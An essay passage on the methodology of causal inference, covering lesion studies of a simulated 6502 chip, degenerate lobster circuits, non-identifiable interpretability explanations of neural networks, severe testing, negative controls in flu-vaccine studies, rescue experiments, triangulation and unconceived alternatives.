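In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik used a joke to show how a part's role can depend on the other parts. He imagined biologists who know no physics trying to find out why an old transistor radio with about a hundred components has stopped working. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component.

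A student in another laboratory then shows that the radio can play without this object, but not without a graphite one, called the Really Important Component. The two camps argue because some radios need the first object and others, apparently identical, need the second. Eventually somebody finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. (The two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands.) Each camp could keep replicating its own result as long as the switch on its radios stayed in the same position.

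Lazebnik also points out that some of the radio's components are tunable. If several are out of tune, the radio will not work, but they will look normal and be connected correctly, so a complete catalogue of parts and wires would miss the fault. He blames biologists' vague diagrams and recommends a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* applies similar reasoning to brain research. In the story, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, picks out the few that cannot display video properly, and finds that they share damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video, but this explains very little about how a computer works.

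### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports such an experiment on a real processor, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon of several chips and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no working controls, so the researchers studied only how the games started up.

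To imitate brain lesions, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of 200 others stopped two games, and disabling any one of the remaining 186 stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors and others were Space Invaders transistors.

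This finding would be perfectly reproducible, because the simulated chip has no randomness and every repeat would give the same lists. Disabling one of these transistors does make Donkey Kong fail while the other two games still start. But the name "Donkey Kong transistor" wrongly suggests that the transistor is specialised for that game, and Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The chip's transistors form simple circuits such as full adders, which add two binary digits and a carried one. A game is a list of instructions stored in memory, and all three games use the same limited set of operations.

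Suppose that a transistor helps to carry a 1 into the fifth binary digit of a sum, and that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame. If disabling the transistor spoils the carry, only Donkey Kong will fail. A tax program that needs the same carry would fail too, and Space Invaders might need it two minutes into a game, long after the test has ended. Whether the transistor looks specific to Donkey Kong therefore depends on which other programs the researchers try and how long they watch. They also considered a fourth game, Asteroids, but kept only the three that reliably produced images. If Asteroids had worked, disabling some of the 186 transistors would probably have stopped two games.

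The mistake comes from assuming that each physical part has a single behavioural function. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) identifies a similar assumption of one-to-one correspondence in how researchers break the brain down into parts. The opposite mistake would be to conclude that the 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect have no function, since some of them may matter later in a game or in another program. The kind of lesion also matters, because a transistor that is stuck on can interfere with its neighbours. The chip might have kept working if the researchers had forced the transistor off instead.

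Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods from neuroscience, with the results in the table. In the table, a register is a small store for a number that the chip is using, and the accumulator is the register that usually holds the result of a calculation.

| Method | What it suggested | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, and the groups reflect how it is wired |
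| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
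| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these findings were correct. Granger causality also indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which they do. But the researchers could sort the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. They recognised the clock, for example, by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

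### How far the microprocessor result extends

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their choice of behaviour made the lesions harder to interpret, because starting a video game involves many kinds of computation at once. If the chip had performed a single mathematical operation, such as addition, at every step, the lesions could have been more informative, because a transistor whose loss spoiled the sum would probably belong to the circuits for addition. They also say that controlling exactly which code was running would have helped. This is possible in a simulated chip, but they wanted conditions closer to those of neuroscience, where it is very difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain.

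Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the study was controversial. One complaint was about the choice of chip. A Slashdot commenter quotes the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer modules.

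The chip is a clear counterexample to the inference from "losing this part stops only this behaviour" to "this part is specialised for this behaviour", and one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unreliable. But the chip cannot show how often the inference fails in brains, which are more specialised than the chip in some respects and also have more redundancy.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding. For Jonas and Kording, it means being able to describe the processor as a hierarchy, from registers and adders down to gates and transistors. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to Lazebnik and the microprocessor study by proposing a more general standard, a faithful and economical summary of the computation. The full list of connections on the chip does not meet this standard because, although faithful,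 it is far too long to be a summary.

Other researchers have accepted the result and built on it. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) cites it when discussing the need for better analysis methods, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses it to argue that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other but not what they compute.

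### Different lobsters, the same rhythm

The microprocessor study concerned one known design. In animals, several different circuits may produce the same behaviour, so even a correct account of one individual's circuit may be wrong for another. A well-studied example is the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons near the stomach. It generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. The pacemaker group, which includes neurons called PD, inhibits the other two groups, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds and fires first, followed by PY.

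In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified circuit in which one model neuron stood for each group. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They also gave each of the seven connections five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron's voltage almost completely.

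In 4,047,375 versions, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, and required all of them to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 versions, or 2.2%, which between them used all 150 combinations of model neurons. Prinz and colleagues show two of these circuits whose output is almost the same, although every conductance they plot differs at least threefold. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a connection or a cell's membrane.)

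Describing the rhythm more precisely did not single out one circuit. The researchers picked one fast, one medium and one slow rhythm and looked for circuits that matched each within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534 circuits for the fast rhythm, 633 for the medium and 207 for the slow. Within each group, most connections still varied over their whole range.

Recordings of a rhythm can identify some features of the circuit that produces it while leaving most of the others open. The connection from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed the strict test, although the researchers had tried strengths up to 100. This connection is also weak in real lobsters. The pacemaker's own rhythm largely determined the length of the cycle.

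Researchers often average measurements from several animals, which Prinz and colleagues say implicitly treats the differences between animals as experimental noise. But the averages can describe a circuit that would not work. As an invented example, suppose that a circuit works only if the product of two conductances is close to 100. One lobster has conductances of 2 and 50, and another has 50 and 2. Both conductances average 26, which gives a product of 676, far above 100. Measuring more lobsters of the same two kinds would make the averages more precise, but they still wouldn't describe any actual lobster.

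The simulations show that very different circuits can produce the rhythm, but not that lobsters use such a wide range. The model leaves out two types of neuron and simplifies the rest. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that a real circuit has to keep working when chemical signals change its neurons and connections, which could rule out many of the half-million versions. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. However, earlier experiments had provided some direct evidence of variation by finding severalfold differences in conductance between the same identified neurons in different animals.

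More recent simulations have produced similar rhythms from different circuits. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, one set of simulated circuits all fired in the same order, but seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compares 100 models that have different parameters but similar output, and tests how well each keeps its rhythm when the parameters change. Such tests could distinguish some circuits that behave alike when undisturbed, but because these are also simulations, they do not resolve Nowotny and colleagues' doubts about real animals.

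### Neural networks with every part in view

Researchers can read and change any number inside an artificial neural network, then restore the original. Those working in mechanistic interpretability try to discover what algorithm a trained network uses and which parts carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single answer. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, the rule for the staircase lamp. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output.

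The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tested every possible part by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

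They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could act as each algorithm's internal gates. To check a match, they ran the network on one input but replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input. If the match is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different assignments of neurons between them.

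In the staircase example, forcing one gate to stay on was enough to distinguish P from Q because the electrician knew which wire came from which gate. In a trained network, the researcher has to decide which neurons count as a gate, and one choice may fit the first algorithm while another fits the second.

As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several rules at once reduced the number, but only up to four rules. These totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this still left more than one explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they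 found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

Interpretability methods can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In its own example, a simple classifier uses the internal activity of a randomised language model to predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The activity evidently preserves some information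 about the words, but this does not mean the model computes their sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

1. Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for their number.
2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
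4. Mismatch: the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

The salmon illustrates estimation error, and the randomised language model combines estimation error with mismatch. Statistical corrections and comparisons with random networks can catch many such failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because measuring uncertainty more carefully does not remove it. One cause of non-identifiability is redundancy, which also misleads experimenters who remove parts one at a time. If several pathways can each produce the behaviour, an explanation based on any one of them may pass the test.

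*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much the explanation depends on the analyst's choices. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable connections and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published software or research. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The same program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and the layers it relied on most.

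Two of these claims picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim, at 41%, was that the model relied on a large circuit mainly in its early layers. The next, at 28%, was that it relied on a small circuit mainly in its late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Much of the disagreement was about size, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the circuits the method found agreed more often than chance, but not by much.

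These results are weaker evidence of non-identifiability than the XOR experiment, where every circuit was perfect. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer on only about half of the examples. Some of the claims conflict because the explanations are poor, not because several good ones exist. All the circuits with 5,000 connections or more led to the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is not evidence for the claim. The study also covers just one model and one task.

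Some researchers answer that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control a system's behavior. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and compare the situation with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method for finding algorithms in networks. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such methods could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Part of Wu and colleagues' 2024 reply was that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and manipulation.

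This is a good reason to use an explanation, but not to believe that it describes the actual mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but points out that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Even for practical purposes, explanations whose predictions have matched on every test so far may differ under new conditions. Designs P and Q predict equally well what the lamp will do when someone flips a switch, but they make different predictions about a broken gate. If the OR gate in P fails and stays off, the lamp will never light, but if either of the first two gates in Q fails in the same way, one setting of the switches will still light it.

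## Tests that can tell one cause from another

The electrician with the sealed staircase controller could tell design P from design Q only with a test that would give different results for the two, such as forcing one gate to stay on. Likewise, an experiment meant to identify a cause needs an expected result that depends on whether the proposed explanation or a rival is correct.

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned this rule into a routine. The researcher lists several hypotheses, designs an experiment in which each possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt also suggested asking anyone who describes an experiment which hypothesis it disproves.

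One of Platt's examples concerns benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists once wondered whether the bonds around the ring alternate between single and double or are all alike. If a chemist attaches two different groups to the ring, alternating bonds allow five distinct compounds and equal bonds allow only three. Chemists found three, and they needed no precise measurements because the hypotheses predicted different counts. But the result excluded only alternating bonds that stay in place. In 1872 August Kekulé proposed that the alternating bonds swap places too quickly for anyone to separate the extra compounds, and this version also predicts three.

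A result can agree precisely with a theory without ruling out its rivals. Platt points out that Bohr's and Schrödinger's very different theories of the atom predict exactly the same Rydberg constant, a number that fixes the colours of light hydrogen gives off. Measuring the constant to more decimal places would not help anyone choose between them.

### How hard the test was to pass

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard for believing the hypothesis that survives, because it and its rival may both be wrong. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the test would probably have shown it to be false, had it been false.

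Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who measure evidence by comparing hypotheses, argued that a single white swan can stringently test the claim that 90% of swans are white, if the alternative is that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the alternative, but in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), Mayo replies that it is poor evidence for the 90% claim. If only half of all swans were white, a random draw would still produce a white one half the time. A random sample of 20 swans, all white, would be much better evidence that most swans are white, because a population with 80% white swans would produce such a sample only about 1% of the time.

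Platt might not disagree, since he calls any conclusion that is not an exclusion insecure. But he emphasizes eliminating hypotheses quickly, while Mayo emphasizes knowing when there is good reason to believe the one that remains. In *Response to Ben Recht's post* (2024), Mayo adds that evidence that an effect is not due to chance does not warrant a claim just because the claim would explain the effect. Hans's long run of correct answers severely tested the claim that he was not guessing, but not the claim that he could count, because he would have done just as well if he couldn't.

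Mayo's standard is easiest to apply in statistics, where the ways a claim can be false often form a known range, such as every average below zero. The ways a claim about a mechanism can be false include artefacts that nobody has listed, and nobody can calculate how likely a test was to catch those. In practice, researchers pick a particular kind of error and choose a design that would reveal it.

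### Negative controls

Many observational studies have found that older people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die during the flu season than those who don't. Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, made the same comparison at a time of year when the vaccine could not have helped. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over during an eight-year period. The table gives relative risks, which are the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

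| | Before flu season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospitalisation for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Before the flu arrived, vaccinated people were already 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people, a larger difference than during flu season. A vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths when there is no flu, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues concluded that this bias could explain the entire apparent benefit during the season.

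They also tried to correct for the bias by adjusting for illnesses in people's medical records, but this made the vaccine look even more protective in all three periods. Without the pre-season figures, a researcher could easily have taken the adjusted estimate for the more accurate one.

The way the difference shrinks also fits this explanation. People who are close to death in autumn presumably rarely go out to get vaccinated, and as they die, the unvaccinated group comes to resemble the vaccinated one. If the bias fades steadily, even a useless vaccine should show a relative risk during the season of about 0.565, halfway between 0.39 and 0.74. The observed figure was 0.56.

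This rough calculation does not show that the vaccine is useless. Flu causes only a small share of winter deaths, so even a good vaccine would lower deaths from all causes by a few per cent, too little to notice here. Randomised trials are better evidence about the vaccine. CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors* reports that the largest and best trial in elderly people, held in the Netherlands, found half as many confirmed flu cases among vaccinated volunteers, though the reduction was only 23% in those over 70.

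The comparison that Jackson and colleagues made before the season is a negative control. It keeps the suspected bias but leaves out any effect of the supposed cause. Laboratory scientists do something similar when they give a drug to cells without its target, as with OTS167 and the cells that had no MELK. (The LK-99 sample without copper sulphide worked the other way round, by keeping the supposed cause and leaving out its rival.)

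A negative control can also show whether an adjustment has worked. MDedge reports that in a later study, led by Michael Jackson and published in 2008, vaccinated older people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. After the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness, this difference essentially disappeared, which gave them a reason to trust the same adjustment during the season.

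Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a valid control outcome must be unaffected by the treatment and open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. A control outcome that the treatment affects will indicate a bias that isn't there, while one that isn't open to the same biases will miss them. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* describes a study of whether COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The researchers used swimmer's ear as the control outcome, assuming that infections and lockdowns would affect both conditions in the same way. That assumption is debatable, since a lockdown that closes swimming pools could affect swimmer's ear far more than myocarditis.

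Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence than failing it. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* makes this point about infections in the first ten days after a COVID-19 vaccination, before the vaccine can protect anyone. An apparent benefit in those days rules out the method of analysis, but finding none does not prove that a later benefit is causal. Small studies also pass too easily. In *Spotlight influenza*, Finnish researchers used hospital admissions outside the flu season as their control and considered remaining bias unlikely if the 95% interval included a ratio of 1. With few patients, the interval would be wide enough to include 1 even if the bias were large.

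Biases in opposite directions can also cancel. In *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) judged 19 of 23 observational studies of flu vaccines to be at high risk of bias. In 14, the problem was confounding by indication, which arises when people who are already ill are more likely to get the vaccine and make it look worse than it is. Two had the opposite bias, where healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, and three had both. A negative control detects only the net bias. If the two biases balanced before the flu season and one then faded faster, the study would pass the check and still give a wrong answer.

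### Rescue experiments

When a function disappears after an experimenter removes a part, the cause may be the missing part or some other damage. In a rescue experiment, the experimenter restores only that part and sees whether the function returns.

In 1849 the German physiologist Arnold Berthold castrated young cockerels. Castrated cockerels normally grow up with small combs and seldom crow or fight. In some of the birds he put a testis back into the abdomen, without reconnecting its old nerves, and they developed into ordinary cocks. Neither the operation nor the loss of the nerves could have caused the usual effects of castration, since the birds that got a testis back had undergone both. Berthold concluded that the testes act on the rest of the body through the blood.

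A rescue can succeed even when the restored part was not the original cause. In the zebrafish experiments, messenger RNA for emilins restored circulation in some embryos whose problem was a lack of a different protein, Egfl7. In the purple rat example, someone who had reduced chemical X in strain B could bring back the colour by restoring X, even though strain B is purple because of its high Y. The rescue would only confirm that the rats need some X to be purple.

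In research on MELK, an RNA slowed cell growth and adding the gene back restored it, yet the same RNA turned out to harm cells without MELK. A researcher who had done only the rescue experiment, adding the gene back, would have had good reason to rule out off-target effects. Experimenters can strengthen this test by also trying a disabled version of the protein. If that version restores growth too, the protein's usual activity cannot be the reason growth returned.

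A failed rescue is harder to interpret. The experimenter may have restored the part too late, in the wrong amount or in the wrong place, or its absence may already have done permanent damage.

### Triangulation

Another approach, called triangulation, is to study the same question with methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, argue that replication is not enough, and give the example of a test in which cells glow when they are active. If the chemicals added to the cells also glow, every repeat will give the same misleading reading, but a test that doesn't rely on light would avoid this error.

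*On triangulation in experimentation* (2019) raises the possibility that laboratory biologists already triangulate routinely. They often combine methods, but the methods can err in the same direction, as RNA interference and inhibitors did with MELK.

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, propose stricter rules. The methods must address the same causal question, and their main sources of bias must be unrelated. Researchers should state the probable direction of each bias, and ideally some biases should be in opposite directions. Running several statistical methods on one set of data does not qualify, because they all share the same measurement errors and unrecorded confounders.

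Two different kinds of study can fail the test too. Suppose researchers want to know whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. One team runs a trial of statins, drugs that lower LDL by blocking an enzyme. Another compares people who inherited different variants of the gene for that enzyme. If blocking the enzyme also affects the heart by some other route, both teams will wrongly credit the whole effect to LDL. Adding variants in unrelated genes would make the evidence more varied, because those variants affect LDL through other mechanisms.

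Lawlor and colleagues examine whether being breastfed lowers a person's later body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

| Approach | Result | Likely effect of the main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies following up to 355,301 people | Lower BMI in breastfed people, but less so after adjustment | Exaggerates a benefit |
| A British group compared with groups in five low- and middle-income countries | Lower BMI with longer breastfeeding in Britain only | Differs between the countries |
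| 2,734 pairs of siblings | Family background seemed to explain the difference, but the estimate was imprecise | Hides a benefit |
| A trial that encouraged breastfeeding among 17,046 mothers in Belarus | No difference in BMI at 6.5 or 11.5 years | Exaggerates a benefit |

In Britain, better-off and more educated mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and their children may be slimmer for other reasons. In the other five countries, such mothers were equally or less likely to breastfeed. If breast milk itself lowered BMI, breastfed children should have had lower BMIs in those countries too.

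Lawlor and colleagues added their own negative control, which was whether mice or pigeons had got into the family's home. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven, and less likely by about the same margin to have had pigeons in the house. They were more likely to have had mice. Breastfeeding could not have affected whether pigeons got in, so the families must have differed in other ways.

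The Belarus trial is especially informative because it found no benefit from breastfeeding, even though its likely bias would have made breastfeeding look beneficial. Mothers who were encouraged to breastfeed might also have adopted healthier habits in general, which would have made their children slimmer. However, a trial of encouragement also dilutes any real effect, because some mothers in both groups would have fed their children the same way without it. The sibling study is also biased toward finding no effect, because mothers had to recall years later how they had fed each child. Both studies could therefore have missed a small benefit. The pigeons and the comparison between countries do not share this weakness, and together the evidence makes a large effect very unlikely.

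Triangulation becomes less convincing when the results disagree and researchers explain the disagreement afterwards. Lawlor and colleagues compare three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. They expected the known biases to exaggerate the effect in drug trials and in studies that follow people over time, but not in genetic studies. Yet the genetic studies gave the largest effect. They suggest this is because people with favourable genes have lower blood pressure all their lives, about 55 years on average in these data, against 13 years in the follow-up studies and fewer than five in the trials. That is plausible, but when they applied the same reasoning to how a mother's blood sugar affects birthweight, the trial result did not fit, and they attributed the mismatch to bias. If researchers can explain a disagreement by either length of exposure or bias, very few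 sets of results would count against the method.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing the methods together so that they complement one another. Planning the methods this way would limit after-the-fact explanations. The National Academies' workshop report, *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), notes that triangulation is still difficult to turn into a standard procedure.

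### Bacterial mesosomes

In the 1950s and 1960s, microscopists discovered what looked like a new part of the bacterial cell, a bag-shaped membrane that they called the mesosome. They agreed for years that it existed, but withdrew the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, after concluding that mesosomes were an artefact of how they prepared bacteria for the electron microscope.

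The philosopher and historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode counts against "robustness", the idea that a result is probably real if several different techniques agree on it. According to Culp's (1994) summary of the argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists prepared specimens in various ways for 15 years and interpreted the images as evidence for mesosomes. Rasmussen also thought their evaluation of experiments was circular, because they judged a technique partly by whether it gave the right result but needed the technique to find out what the right result was.

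Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research supports robustness. Microscopists eventually identified mesosomes as an artefact because the more robust body of data was against them.

Both are partly right, because they are talking about different stages. Many early techniques fixed the cells with chemicals before slicing them. If fixation creates the membranes, all those techniques will show mesosomes whether or not living bacteria have them, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Freezing the cells very quickly without fixing them was a better test because it could give a different result, and cells prepared this way showed few or no mesosomes. Culp's standard gives the right answer once such techniques are available, but someone who counted techniques in the mid-1960s would have got the wrong one. They would have needed to suspect fixation to see that the techniques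 were not independent.

### Known-answer checks

Researchers can partly escape Rasmussen's circle by testing a method on cases where they already know the answer. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook on analysing medical records, calls these cases control hypotheses. The method should find an effect in the cases that have one and no effect in the rest.

*Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* used both positive and negative controls. The researchers first confirmed that their method detected the well-established link between COVID-19 and fatigue. They then tested three outcomes with no expected link to the disease and found no significant association. They also planned to compare 605,453 people vaccinated against flu on odd-numbered days with 571,291 vaccinated on even-numbered days, expecting no difference.

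The comparison of odd and even days is a weak safeguard. It could reveal a programming error or a method that finds differences too readily. But healthier people have no reason to prefer odd-numbered days, so the check could not reveal a bias from differences in health. A study could easily pass it even if closer medical attention after an infection, rather than the virus, produced the result.

Researchers can estimate how wrong a method usually is by testing it on many cases where the answer is known. Suppose they apply it to 50 drugs that do not cause a certain disease and get relative risks mostly between 1.1 and 1.6. A relative risk of 1.4 for a new drug could then reflect the method's usual error, however narrow the confidence interval. Bots and colleagues describe formal versions of this idea. The first used 37 known negatives in one case and 67 in another. Researchers can also make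 artificial positives, for example by doubling the number of cases of an unrelated disease among people who took a drug and checking whether the method gives a relative risk of 2. Both procedures assume that the method's errors in the test cases resemble its error in the new one.

One test of a method is to apply it to a system whose workings are already known. Neuroscientists' methods failed this test on a microprocessor. Another test uses networks with random weights, which contain no learned algorithm, so a method that reports finding one must be wrong. Failing on a known system is a serious warning, but passing is less reassuring, because the known system may be simpler than the unknown one or may lack the feature that causes trouble, such as redundancy.

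### Wide measurement

All these designs require someone to suspect a particular kind of error. John Wentworth, who invented the purple rats, recommends measuring many things to find errors that nobody suspects. His two "laws" of experiment design are that you are not measuring what you think you are measuring, and that if you measure enough different things, you may find out what you are really measuring.

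Wentworth's main example comes from a start-up where he worked as a data scientist. The company tested changes to its sign-up pages by showing different versions to different visitors, and some changes raised or lowered the share of people who clicked through by about 10%. Then he noticed something odd in the daily figures, checked the server logs, and found that pages loaded more slowly when the site was busy. A delay of 300 milliseconds went with a 30% drop in clicks, and a delay of several seconds with a drop of more than 80%. Some of the earlier changes had apparently worked because they altered the delay, although the team had credited the content of the screens. For example, swapping two screens could put the slow one later, where fewer visitors noticed it.

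The logs were valuable because nobody had collected them to test an idea about delay. But they did not prove that delay was the cause, because the site was slow when it was busy, and a sudden crowd of visitors may include many who were never going to sign up. Wentworth could have checked whether delay mattered by adding a short one for randomly chosen visitors at quiet times.

The first law is an exaggeration. Wentworth defends it by saying that when researchers understand a system well enough to measure what they intend, they can usually predict the result and so learn nothing. Drug trials are a clear exception. A trial can measure deaths accurately, and randomisation shows that the treatment made the difference, yet the result is often surprising. The law is more reasonable as a description of new research on poorly understood systems.

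The main objection to the second law is that more measurements produce more chance findings. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. With 100 outcomes, it is over 99%. Mayo imagines a drug company whose trial finds no benefit. Its head orders analysts to search through subgroups of patients, and then through other measures of lung function, until something looks positive. The search doesn't change the likelihood ratio calculated from the chosen result, but it makes a false success very probable, so the claim has not passed a severe test even if it is true.

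The objection is to what researchers conclude from the measurements, not to making them. Searching many variables is a good way to find a hypothesis, and testing it on new data, with the outcome fixed in advance, removes the selection problem. At the start-up, the search would have produced the idea about delay, and randomising the delay would have tested it.

Wentworth also shows how reproducibility can help in this search. In an example Wentworth uses elsewhere, early scientists want to know what determines a sled's speed on a slope. Almost anything might matter, including the weather, the phase of the moon and curses. After trial and error, they find that the sled always reaches the same speed if they control about a dozen variables. They can then ignore the phase of the moon, which changed between runs without changing the result.

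This reasoning applies only to factors that varied between runs. If all the runs took place in one laboratory, they do not show that altitude is irrelevant.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Even a well-designed test usually compares only explanations that someone has already proposed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he uses the history of science to argue that researchers have repeatedly settled on the best theory available without imagining others that fitted the evidence equally well, including some that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, proposed that the parts of a parent's body release particles that build the same parts in the offspring. He did not seriously consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

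Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, getting the result again after changing the procedure to remove the artefact raised the probability of the mechanism from 0.6 to 0.96. Suppose the researcher had first set aside 10% for explanations nobody had thought of, and had assumed that they predict the result as well as the mechanism does. The starting probabilities are then 0.54 for the mechanism, 0.36 for the artefact and 0.10 for the unknown explanations. The same success raises the mechanism only to 0.82 and the unknown explanations to 0.15. Further successes cannot raise the mechanism above 0.84. The 10% is invented, and researchers cannot calculate the real figure because nobody can say what an unknown explanation predicts.

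Stanford's examples are mostly grand theories about things nobody could observe at the time. The problem is probably less severe for a narrow negative conclusion, such as that OTS167 does not need MELK to stop cells growing, because a new explanation for how the drug works would not show that it needs MELK after all.

Some tests can also reveal that an explanation is false before anyone has thought of the true one. Jackson and colleagues suspected that healthier people were getting vaccinated, but their comparison did not depend on this suspicion. It would have produced the same warning sign if anything else had made vaccinated people less likely to die before the flu arrived. It would have missed a bias that began only with the flu season, and someone would have had to think of such a bias before they could test for it.
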